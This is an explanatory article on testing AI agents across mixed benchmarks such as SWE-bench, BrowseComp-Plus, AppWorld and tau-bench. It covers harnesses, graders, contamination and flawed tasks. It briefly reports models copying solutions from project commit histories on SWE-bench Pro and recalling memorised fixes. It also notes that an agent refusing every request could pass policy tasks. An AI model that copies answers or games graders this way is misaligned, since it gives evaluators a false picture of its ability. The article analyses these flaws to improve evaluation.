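# Testing one AI agent on many kinds of task: what mixed benchmarks show about general competence

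## What is a general-purpose agent, and how is one tested?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) joined to software that lets it do things such as run commands, search the web, edit files or write to a customer. The agent works through a task in many steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Most developers build an agent for one line of work, such as repairing software, and test it on a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method) from that same line of work. A general-purpose agent is meant to also work in settings its developers did not customise it for. To test this, some evaluators run one agent, unchanged, on a mixed set, which is a group of benchmarks that cover different kinds of task.

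Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, a system that independently accomplishes tasks on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own processes and tool use. Evaluators can work despite this disagreement as long as they state exactly which parts they tested.

### One agent at work

A short demonstration from *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with eight environments, shows all the parts. An agent controls a Linux computer and is asked how many files are in the directory "/etc". It runs the command that lists the directory. The list is too long and gets cut off, so the agent runs another command that counts the entries instead. The computer returns 220, and the agent submits that as its answer.

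The *model* is the trained language model that writes each step, which in this example is a line of reasoning followed by a command. It cannot run anything itself. The *harness*, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It passes the question to the model, extracts the command from the model's text, sends the command to the computer, returns the output to the model and repeats the process. Many harnesses also add tools, memory or a planning stage, but the one in this example does little more than repeat this loop. The *agent* is the model and the harness together. *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes this as $\text{Agent}_{m,h} = H_h[M_m]$, where model $m$ runs inside harness $h$. Changing either one produces a different agent, which may earn a different score.

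The *environment* is whatever the agent observes and acts on, in this case the Linux system. The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can take at each step. Here it is enormous because it includes any valid shell command, as well as submitting an answer or declaring the task finished. Other AgentBench tasks have much narrower action spaces. In a shopping task the agent can search and click, and in a puzzle task it can only ask yes-or-no questions.

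A *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether 220 is right. For the operating-system tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote checking scripts, and an answer counts as correct only if every script for that task finishes without an error. An agent that has not answered within eight rounds fails the task. This part of the benchmark has 144 tasks, and the *success rate* is the share that the agent completes. Even this small task is ambiguous, because the counting command includes subdirectories, so whether 220 is marked correct depends on how the script's author interpreted "files".

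A good grader checks the result of an agent's actions rather than relying on what the agent writes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer their flight is booked, where the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The same guide points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. It also notes that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run several trials of each task.

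### Built for one job or for many

A domain agent has tools and components that suit one field, and usually an environment to match. *Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 post from the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, defines the core capability of a general-purpose agent as "operating effectively in unfamiliar environments and solving tasks without environment-specific manual tuning". The post also describes adapting with "minimal re-engineering", which is more realistic, since somebody has to connect the agent to each new environment. The definition excludes *tailoring*, which means changing an agent's prompts, tools or control loop to suit one benchmark.

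In practice, the two types overlap. Anthropic developed Claude Code for programming, but its staff then began using it for research, video creation and note-taking, according to the ICLR post. Many components of a coding agent, such as planning, memory and error handling, are not specific to code.

A score in one domain also doesn't distinguish a general-purpose agent from a specialised one. The post compares SWE-agent, a specialised system for repairing software, with mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down program whose core has 131 lines of code, compared with SWE-agent's 4,161. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, SWE-agent solved 67% and mini-SWE-agent 65%, both using the model Claude 4 Sonnet. Mini-SWE-agent also cost about a seventh as much per task. To find out which system would still work in another domain, such as customer service, an evaluator would have to test both there.

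The Open Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking from 2026, runs agents on six benchmarks without tuning the agents to any of them. It treats generality as "a spectrum, not a binary label", so an agent is more general the more capable it remains as the range of jobs widens. The leaderboard's definition also requires a reasonable cost, because a system that handles everything at ruinous expense is not general "in any way that matters".

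The first half of that view is hard to dispute, but the condition about cost is more questionable. Cost matters to anyone choosing an agent to deploy, but if it were part of the definition of generality, then halving a model's price would make every agent using that model more general without enabling it to do anything new. The leaderboard mostly avoids this problem by reporting success and cost separately. One entry succeeds on 73% of tasks at $8.54 each and another on 62% at $0.66, so readers can decide for themselves whether the extra eleven points are worth $7.88 more per task. It seems better to keep cost separate when defining generality, too.

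### Three claims about breadth

People who call an agent general may mean that it does many kinds of task, that it does them all equally well, or that it can handle kinds that are new to it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of an agent when the others are false.

The claim that an agent can do many kinds of task is the easiest to test, but the test needs a pass mark. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites an influential definition by Morris and colleagues, which defines breadth as the range of tasks where a system reaches a target level of performance. If the target is low enough, almost any chatbot counts as broad. The paper uses a six-level scale, from no ability in any domain (G.0) to the full range of human cognitive tasks (G.5). It places the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which is masterly at one game, at G.1, and ChatGPT-3.5, which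 was passable at many tasks but could not take actions online, at G.3.

The range of tasks in a test also does not show how many of them an agent can do, a distinction Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw in *AGIBenchmark*. They ran 15 models in one fixed harness on the same 24 families of task, from rail bookings to invoice matching to software repair. In the ordinary version of the tasks, the two strongest models completed 22 of the 24 and three models completed none.

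People should be wary of treating even scores across benchmarks as evidence that an agent is equally good at everything. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents take six tasks of four questions each. Both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly, an average of 0.625. Agent A looks like the generalist because it gets something right in every task and its scores vary little (a variance of 0.016), while Agent B fails two tasks completely and has a variance of 0.203.

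Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then sort the same 24 questions differently. When they group the questions by subject, they find that Agent A failed every question in one of the four subjects, a gap the original tasks had hidden by mixing subjects together. When they sort the questions by difficulty, they find that Agent B is reliable on the easy ones and much worse on the hard ones, while Agent A is inconsistent at every level. They propose that an agent is general to the extent that it covers *all* tasks up to some level of difficulty. By that standard, Agent B is more general than Agent A.

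The formal version starts from a curve. Let $\psi_j(h)$ be the average success of agent $j$ on tasks of difficulty $h$. The agent's capability is the area under the curve,

$$\Psi_j = \int_0^\infty \psi_j(h)\,dh,$$

and its generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread. A curve that stays at 1 up to some difficulty and then drops straight to 0 has the greatest possible generality, wherever the drop comes. So a weak agent can be very general, if it does every simple thing and nothing else, and a powerful one can be narrow.

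All of this depends on a measure of difficulty that works across tasks, which mixed sets of agent benchmarks seldom include. Without one, a score of 60% on both code repair and customer service doesn't show that an agent is equally good at them, because the customer-service tasks may be easier.

The ICLR post's definition rests on the claim that a general-purpose agent can handle unfamiliar kinds of task, which is also the hardest claim to test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs is handling new examples of a known task. A household robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee is handling situations its makers could not list in advance, but within one broad area of activity. A still broader degree is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features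 with earlier ones.

The paper also distinguishes between tasks that are new to a system and tasks that are new to its developers. Developers who know a task can build their own knowledge of it into the system, so a proper test of flexibility would use tasks unknown to both. Adding more published benchmarks to a test does not meet that standard, because developers can still prepare for every item. The paper grants that such collections are useful but argues that they do not directly assess flexibility or generality.

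That complaint was about the benchmarks of 2019, but it also applies to mixed sets of public agent benchmarks. The Open Agent Leaderboard describes its settings as "unfamiliar", which is true only in the sense that nobody adjusted the harness for each benchmark. The model's developers knew that these benchmarks existed and may have trained it on many similar tasks. The usual experiment is therefore fairly direct evidence of whether an agent can do many kinds of task, but only weak evidence of whether it could cope with a kind that is new to both the agent and the people who built it.

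### From single domains to mixed sets

Before language-model agents existed, researchers already wanted to test one agent on many tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave them an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games for evaluating "general, domain-independent agents". The tasks varied a great deal, but all were games for the same console.

When language models began to act as agents, most tests again covered a single environment. Liu and colleagues criticized this in 2023 and built AgentBench in response. Besides the Linux computer, it included a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, a simulated household, a shop and a set of websites. They tested 27 models with the same simple prompting method, so the results compare models but show little about harnesses. GPT-4 performed best, but they judged that it still fell short of a practically usable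 agent.

A few months later Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, objected that closed environments like AgentBench's risk measuring how well an assistant has learned particular software interfaces. They wrote 466 questions for the open world. One asks for the enrolment figure of an acne trial as listed on a US government website (the answer is 90). Harder questions require many steps and several tools. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. By 2025 the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, on the 165 questions with public answers. GAIA covers varied subjects, but every task ends in a short factual answer. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, partly to avoid spamming real websites.

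*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 200 specialised agent benchmarks since 2024. It notes that developers typically report results on only a few popular ones, which leaves it unclear whether progress is broad. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had already brought nine benchmarks into one system. According to the ICLR post, though, each benchmark came with its own fixed agent setup, so users could change the model but could not run the same agent on all nine. The post described five levels of agent evaluation and placed no existing evaluation at the top level, which requires running any agent, in its native form, across different environments.

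The Open Agent Leaderboard is an attempt at that. Other researchers in 2026 sought breadth in different ways. Shi and colleagues converted more than 80 existing benchmarks to a common format and ran 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 of them. For *OmniaBench*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built new environments for a wide range of business and consumer uses, and found that leading models still had different strengths.

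The six benchmarks on the Open Agent Leaderboard cover four kinds of task. In SWE-bench the agent changes real code. In BrowseComp+ it researches open-ended questions by searching documents. In AppWorld it can choose from hundreds of operations across a set of everyday apps. In the remaining three, all from the TauBench family, it talks with an airline, retail or telecom customer and helps them while following a *policy*, the company's written rules on what the agent may do.

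## What do code-change and open-ended research tasks demand?

Benchmarks for repairing software and for finding obscure facts test very different skills but use the same format. The agent gets one written request, works alone until it decides to stop, and submits something a grader can check without looking at how the agent produced it. The submission is a change to a program's code in SWE-bench, and a short answer to a question in BrowseComp and its offshoot BrowseComp-Plus (called "BrowseComp+" on the Open Agent Leaderboard).

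### A SWE-bench task from issue to grade

The tasks in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user who finds a bug files an *issue*, a programmer proposes a fix in a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers merge the fix if they accept it. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

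The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The issue averages 195 words, and the code averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The agent returns a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The original programmers' patches changed an average of 33 lines, so a large part of the job is finding the few lines to change.

A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The *pass-to-pass* tests already pass and must still pass afterward, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The agent never learns which tests these are, and it fails the task if any test in either group fails.

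One of the smaller tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints its title and the maintainers' fix. The problem is that Django's login function queries the database even when it has no username to look up. The agent has to find that function and notice that some sites identify people by another field, such as an email address. On those sites the username starts out empty, and the function fills it in from the other field. The maintainers' patch therefore adds two lines just after that step, which end the function if the username or password is still missing.

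If an agent put the same two lines at the top of the function, they would still prevent the pointless query, but they would also block every login on a site that uses email addresses. A pass-to-pass test would catch this mistake if the project already had a test that logs in with a different field.

Jimenez and colleagues describe a real failure of this sort. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a model edited the correct function but rewrote it as if a certain setting were always on. A test with the setting off exposed the error.

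Besides writing code, the agent therefore has to locate the fault in a large codebase, work out why the code behaves as it does and foresee what else a change will affect. In the 2023 experiments, the models could not explore the code themselves, so a search program picked files for them. In one setup it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues with files picked by the search program, and only 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmers had edited. These scores suggest that finding the right file was only a small part of the problem for models of that time.

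Code-change tasks leave out some ordinary parts of a programmer's job. When an issue is vague, the agent can't ask the person who filed it and must guess. It also has no policy to follow. Because the grader only runs tests, the agent can pass with code that no maintainer would want to accept.

The agent gets no signal that it has finished. It can write a short script that reproduces the bug and run the project's existing tests. But it can't check whether its reading of the issue matches the hidden tests, so it has to decide for itself when to submit.

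### The rise and decline of SWE-bench Verified

Hidden tests are fair only if the issue contains enough information to pass them, and many issues did not. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores one of its settings and asks whether they have missed something. To pass, the agent's code must display a particular warning, word for word, but the maintainers chose that wording in a discussion the agent cannot see.

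OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They objected to the tests for 61.1% of the tasks and to the issue description for 38.3%, and the screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, though both benchmarks are now dated. Most of the 500 tasks are modest repairs. The developers estimated that 196 of them would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

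Verified became the standard measure of coding agents, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on it. One reason was that many tasks were still unfair. OpenAI had picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs, but the issue describes only one.

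OpenAI's other reason was contamination: models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce either the human fix or specific wording from the issue. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

GPT-5.2 recalled the Django fix from a fragment of the issue's title, naming the right file and function and writing the right check. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 labelled its version approximate, and it put the check at the top of the function, the mistake that would lock out people who log in by email. A model that remembers a fix may therefore still fail the task, but the memory gives it the right location and roughly the right code, which is most of the work in a task this small. The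 recall is evidence of contamination, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall, so it is unclear how much contamination inflates scores.

The two problems together make recent scores hard to interpret. The engineers found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI considers these tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. An agent that solved only the other tasks would score about 84%. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% for its model Claude Mythos 5, according to a table compiled by R&D World (2026). If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model passed at least about 59 of the flawed ones. Some of those passes could be good guesses about what a maintainer would have done, since o3 also solved some of these tasks some of the time. But the points above 84% are hard to treat as evidence of skill at repairing software.

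The tests also let bad patches through. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, looked at the 30 best entries on the official leaderboard as of September 2026. Other researchers had rechecked these entries' passing patches with stronger tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. The top ten entries scored roughly 76% to 80%, less than four percentage points apart, and Dong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now puts the label "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

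Contamination distorts comparisons of harnesses less than comparisons of models. Two agents built on the same model have the same memory of old fixes, so that memory can't easily explain a large gap between their scores. In 2024, for example, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

### Harder coding benchmarks

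When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, another set of tasks from real software projects, but it later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Shi and colleagues had already found one whose tests require particular identifiers and log-message formats that the instructions never mention, much like the Pylint task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the record of past changes to the code). The best score in the June 2026 table, again from Claude Mythos 5, is 80.3%, which is higher than one would expect if 30% of the tasks are broken.

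Cognition's FrontierCode is meant to measure something SWE-bench left out. According to Anthropic, a model has to solve hard programming problems and also write code good enough for a well-maintained product in real use. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks that require changes to open-source projects, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The grader combines tests with a rubric that a model applies, and a solution that fails any essential check scores zero on that task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, lists scores of 49.1% for that model and 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also lists 69.9% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE v2, another successor to SWE-bench.

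Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 related tasks, which an agent carries out through a computer's command line. OpenAI reported a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to InfoQ (2026).

FrontierCode's tasks are private, which should make contamination much less likely but also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. OpenAI could discover the faults in Verified and Pro only because both were open to examination. A private benchmark built from real projects could easily have similar faults that outsiders can't find. Grading with FrontierCode's rubric also involves a model's judgement, whereas SWE-bench needed only a program that runs tests.

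### A BrowseComp question from clue to answer

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 with 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) explains that each question writer started from a fact and described it through several characteristics, each shared by many other things. The answer had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change. The writers also confirmed that several OpenAI models failed the question and that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes.

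*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a question. The agent has to name a fictional character who occasionally addresses the audience directly, was helped by selfless ascetics in his backstory, and is known for his humour. The character had a television show that aired between the 1960s and 1980s and ran for fewer than 50 episodes.

Typing all of this into a search engine probably won't work, because there may be no page that mentions every clue. When Chen and colleagues used whole questions as search queries, the best of five search programs placed only 14.5% of the supporting documents among its top five results. The agent therefore has to choose which clue to search for first. Funny characters and short-lived shows are too common to be useful starting points, but few characters have been helped by ascetics. So an agent might search for characters whom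 monks or hermits rescued, list them, and drop anyone who never had a television show. It would then look up the dates and number of episodes for each remaining name. Each check takes a few minutes, but finding the right name may take twenty searches or more.

The agent finally submits an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence percentage. In BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 grades the exact answer by comparing it with a reference answer, under instructions not to solve the question itself or argue for any other answer. This keeps grading simple and fairly consistent, but a lucky guess earns full marks, and a mistake in the reference answer counts against any agent that gets the question right. Chen and colleagues found one such mistake in a BrowseComp question about an author who later returned to acting. The author and the actor were two different people with the same name.

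These "open-ended research" tasks are open-ended only in how the agent searches. It can take any path, but only one answer is acceptable. The agent needs to persist, rephrase failed searches and track which candidates meet which clues. It does not need to write a report, weigh conflicting expert opinions or decide what is worth asking. As in SWE-bench, it has no user to consult and no policy to obey, but here it also has nothing to change or break. OpenAI compared BrowseComp to programming competitions, which are a useful but incomplete test of a coding agent.

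### What a fixed document collection changes

The web changes, so two agents that run the same search a month apart may see different pages. A score on live BrowseComp also reflects the quality of the agent's commercial search engine. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which the agent searches with a tool the evaluators supply.

To build it, Chen and colleagues gave o3 the original questions and answers and told it to find web pages that support each clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 returned no usable evidence and 137 because they could not download pages the questions relied on. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the other 1,005 questions, and 830 remained.

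The researchers also added misleading documents to the collection. They used a model to split each question into about seven simpler ones, such as which television shows had fewer than 50 episodes, and added the pages that Google returned for these. Many of these pages match only one clue, so they look promising to an agent that has not kept the rest of the question in mind. On average, a question has about six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

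The researchers kept everything else fixed and changed only the search tool, comparing BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches by meaning. Switching from BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 14.3% to 36.8%. Comparisons of agents on research tasks can therefore mislead, because a better search tool can add more points than a better model.

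In another experiment, the models were given every supporting document instead of having to search. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with the better tool. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, went from 10.4% to 83.3%. Both models could work out most answers from the right pages, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can find those pages.

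Persistence seems to explain much of the difference between models. Qwen3-32B ran fewer than one search per question on average, even though it was instructed to use the search tool. GPT-5 ran about 22. When Chen and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. The model also reasoned at greater length, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the extra searches.

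The question gives an agent a better rule for when to stop than a SWE-bench issue does, because a candidate that fits every clue is very likely right. But the agent has to apply the rule itself, and weak models do this badly. Qwen3-32B typically searched once, then gave an answer with fairly high confidence. Its stated confidence was off by about 60 percentage points, and since it was right only a tenth of the time, most of that error must be overconfidence.

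An agent searching a fixed collection does not have to navigate websites or use tools such as online maps, which is part of what makes web research difficult. Chen and colleagues removed 42 questions that depended on distances from Google Maps. The 830 remaining questions may also be easier than the original 1,266, because some of the others were dropped when neither o3 nor the annotators could find enough evidence, even though they already knew the answer.

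The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To test whether this mattered, the researchers expanded it to about 9.8 million documents and concluded that search tools and agents compared the same way. But they tried the larger collection with only two models, neither of which scored above 11% on either version, so the test is thin support for that conclusion and shows little about how a strong agent would perform.

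### Where the research benchmarks stand

When BrowseComp came out, OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved about half of it. By June 2026 the top scores were close to the ceiling. In the R&D World table, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents working together, while GPT-5.5 scores 84.4%. Both Mythos 5 scores use the same model, so the five-point gain comes from the change of harness. Some of the remaining failures are probably due to flaws in the benchmark. Besides the question about the author and the actor, Chen and colleagues removed 13 others whose answers were ambiguous or not unique, and those questions are still in the original set.

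GPT-5's 70.1% on BrowseComp-Plus dates from 2025 and should also be treated as a historical result. Researchers still use the benchmark, but some have moved to much larger collections. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search methods for research agents, uses BrowseComp-Plus alongside two newer sets. One has 232 questions and about 6 million Wikipedia articles. The other applies BrowseComp-Plus questions to 553 million web documents that others had collected for a different purpose, keeping only questions for which the collection contains evidence for every reasoning step. This largely addresses the worry about size while keeping the documents fixed.

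Developers have begun to report other tests. Anthropic's November 2026 comparison includes neither BrowseComp nor SWE-bench Verified. For research, it lists WANDR, a test of agentic search. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 82.1% on WANDR under a relaxed scoring rule, up from 68.7% for the previous version.

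## What do broad action spaces and rule-bound conversations demand?

In AppWorld and the TauBench family, the agent acts on fictional people's accounts. It sends money, cancels orders and changes flight bookings, and the grader checks what the accounts contain afterward. A mistake here could do more damage than in software repair, where the agent works on a copy of the code, or in research, where it only reads. AppWorld tests whether an agent can choose the right actions from hundreds of possible ones. The TauBench benchmarks come from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents and writes the name as τ-bench. They offer far fewer actions, but the agent must also talk to a customer and obey a policy.

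### Paying friends in AppWorld

AppWorld dates from 2024 and contains working imitations of nine apps: Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, a phone and a file system. The database behind them has 370,000 rows about roughly 100 invented people, according to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models on AppWorld tasks. The agent operates the apps through 457 *APIs*, functions that a program can call, such as one for sending a payment. It writes a short piece of Python code to call some of these functions, and it reads the output before writing the next piece. Writing code lets it repeat a call for every item in a list, or make a call only if a condition holds.

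CAMEL-AI's *Live Talk on "AppWorld"* describes a task in which the user owes money to friends on Splitwise, an app for sharing expenses, and wants the agent to pay them on Venmo, a payment app. The agent has to look up the functions it needs in a helper app called ApiDocs. It gets the user's login details from another helper app, logs in to Splitwise and retrieves the balances, leaving out any friends who owe the user money instead. It then has to find each friend's Venmo account, and a first name may not be enough to tell two people apart. Finally, it runs a loop that sends each friend the right amount. If the Venmo balance runs out halfway through, the agent has to detect the error and pay the remaining friends some other way, without paying anyone twice.

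The grader inspects the final state of the database, not the code. The benchmark's developers wrote several checks for each task by hand, and the agent must pass them all. According to Steel.dev's *AppWorld* page, the checks accept different routes to the same result and also test for collateral damage, meaning changes the task did not call for. An agent that pays every friend correctly but also deletes an email would fail.

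Deciding what counts as damage takes some judgement. A considerate assistant might also record the payments in Splitwise to clear the debts. The user did not ask for this, and the agent would still pass only if the developers chose to allow that change.

The 750 tasks are variations on 250 scenarios, and the usual score is the share of tasks the agent completes. Princeton HAL's *AppWorld Challenge* page also describes a stricter score, scenario goal completion, which counts a scenario only if the agent completes every variation of it. An agent gets no credit for a scenario if its code works only with the details of one variation.

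Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page collects results from the public leaderboard. GPT-4.1 completed 62% of tasks and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 47%, but Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, completed 73%. The entries use different harnesses, and some developers may have trained their models on AppWorld's practice tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to which model is better. All three models are also old as of late 2026.

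### Choosing among 457 functions

The difficulty of a broad action space depends on how familiar the actions are, as well as how many there are. A Linux command line accepts endless commands, but the common ones appear many times in a model's training data. AppWorld's functions are specific to AppWorld, so the agent has to learn from the documentation what each one does and what inputs it needs.

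The agent also has to combine API calls. *Position* (2026), a paper on how agents might improve themselves, reports that a task uses 9.5 APIs on average and up to 26, and that the output of one call often serves as the input to another. There are 169 ways to choose two calls in order from 13 functions, but about 209,000 from 457. A sensible agent rules out most of these at once, since a request about debts has little to do with Spotify. The harder choices are between functions that look alike. Venmo and Splitwise both deal with payments, for example, but recording a payment in Splitwise doesn't send any money.

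The τ-bench family has much smaller action spaces. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) counts 28 tools in the original τ-bench and 38 in its successor, τ²-bench. Those 38 are split among three separate businesses, so an agent has only 12 or 13 tools in any one conversation. The tasks are also shorter, at about three tool calls on average.

Some harnesses narrow the agent's options with *tool shortlisting*. Before the agent acts, a search program or a model compares the request with the description of every tool and passes on only the most relevant tools. The agent then has less to read and fewer similar functions to confuse. Some entries on the Open Agent Leaderboard use shortlisting, which affects their scores.

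The shortlist may omit a function the agent needs. Suppose a shortlisting program includes each necessary function 98% of the time, and a task needs ten of them. If the omissions are independent, the program includes all ten only about 82% of the time ($0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$). Some needs also become apparent only partway through the task, such as adding a bank card when the Venmo balance runs out. A harness can reduce this problem by letting the agent request another shortlist or search the full documentation.

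### Serving a customer under a policy

Sierra released τ-bench in 2024 with two businesses, a shop and an airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company and reprinted the corrected policies for the older two. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read and change it with 12 tools, and its policy covers things such as baggage allowances, refunds and when a customer may switch flights. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

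Another language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one retail task, the customer wants to remove an air purifier from an order. If the shop can't do that, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Otherwise he wants to keep the order. He reveals these wishes gradually, as the agent tells him what is possible. If the agent is wrong about how refunds work, the customer may agree to a cancellation he should have declined.

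Many tasks include a request that the agent should refuse. Suppose an airline customer booked an economy ticket five days ago, has no travel insurance and wants to cancel because her plans have changed. The agent first needs her user ID, the reservation and her reason for cancelling. It then compares these with the policy, which allows cancellation only if at least one of four conditions holds:

- she booked within the last 24 hours;
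- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is for business class;
- she has insurance that covers her reason.

None of them applies, so the agent has to refuse. The policy includes a warning that the cancellation tool does not check the rules, so nothing in the software would stop the agent from cancelling anyway. The agent also may not transfer her to a human, because the policy allows transfers only for requests outside the agent's scope. If she then asks for compensation, the agent has to refuse that too, because the policy allows it only for cancelled or delayed flights.

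The grader compares the final database with a target state, which in this case is the unchanged reservation. An agent that cancels the booking fails, even if it carefully confirmed her details. But an agent that refuses without looking anything up also leaves the reservation unchanged, so it passes. A few tasks also check what the agent told the customer. The benchmark therefore needs plenty of requests that the policy permits, so that an agent cannot do well by refusing everyone.

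A fixed target can also penalise a clever solution. The airline policy lets customers move to a higher cabin if they pay the difference, and cancel business-class tickets. As written, it seems to allow this customer to upgrade to business class and then cancel for a refund. The airline probably didn't intend that, but an agent that suggested it would arguably be following the rules. The agent would still fail a task whose target is an unchanged booking.

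### When the customer has tools too

In the retail and airline tasks, the customer can only talk. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has a simulated phone with 30 tools for checking and changing its settings. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, but it cannot access the phone.

Barres and colleagues formalise this as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, a model of several players who each see part of a situation and share one goal. At each turn, either the agent or the customer sends a message or uses a tool, and only the player who used the tool sees its result. A function $\mathcal{R}: \mathcal{S} \to [0,1]$ then scores the final state, which includes both databases.

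One customer reports that his phone shows "No Service". The benchmark has switched on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card, but neither he nor the agent knows this. In a successful run, the agent finds his account and asks him to check airplane mode. It is on, so the agent has him turn it off, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone does not recognise it, and has him remove and reinsert it, which restores the signal. To pass, the agent must leave the phone connected to the network. The grader does not judge the quality of its explanations.

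Barres and colleagues built these tasks by combining small faults like the two above. A program confirmed that the intended repairs fix each combination and that the problem remains until all the repairs are complete. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

The researchers also tried removing the customer and giving the agent direct control of the phone. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the tasks when it had to guide the customer, and 18 percentage points more when it worked alone. For o4-mini, the difference was 25 points. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of communicating and coordinating with another person. That probably explains most of it, but the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success. Some of the gain may come from that summary, and some from no longer depending on a simulated customer who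 makes mistakes.

The agents struggled with long tasks as well as with communication. They almost never succeeded with a customer when a task required more than seven actions, and even when working alone they did much worse on long tasks than on short ones.

### Succeeding every time

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly for every customer who makes it. The τ-bench papers therefore report $\text{pass}^k$, the chance that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at a task. Let $p_i$ be its chance of completing task $i$ on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the average over $N$ tasks is

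$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k.$$

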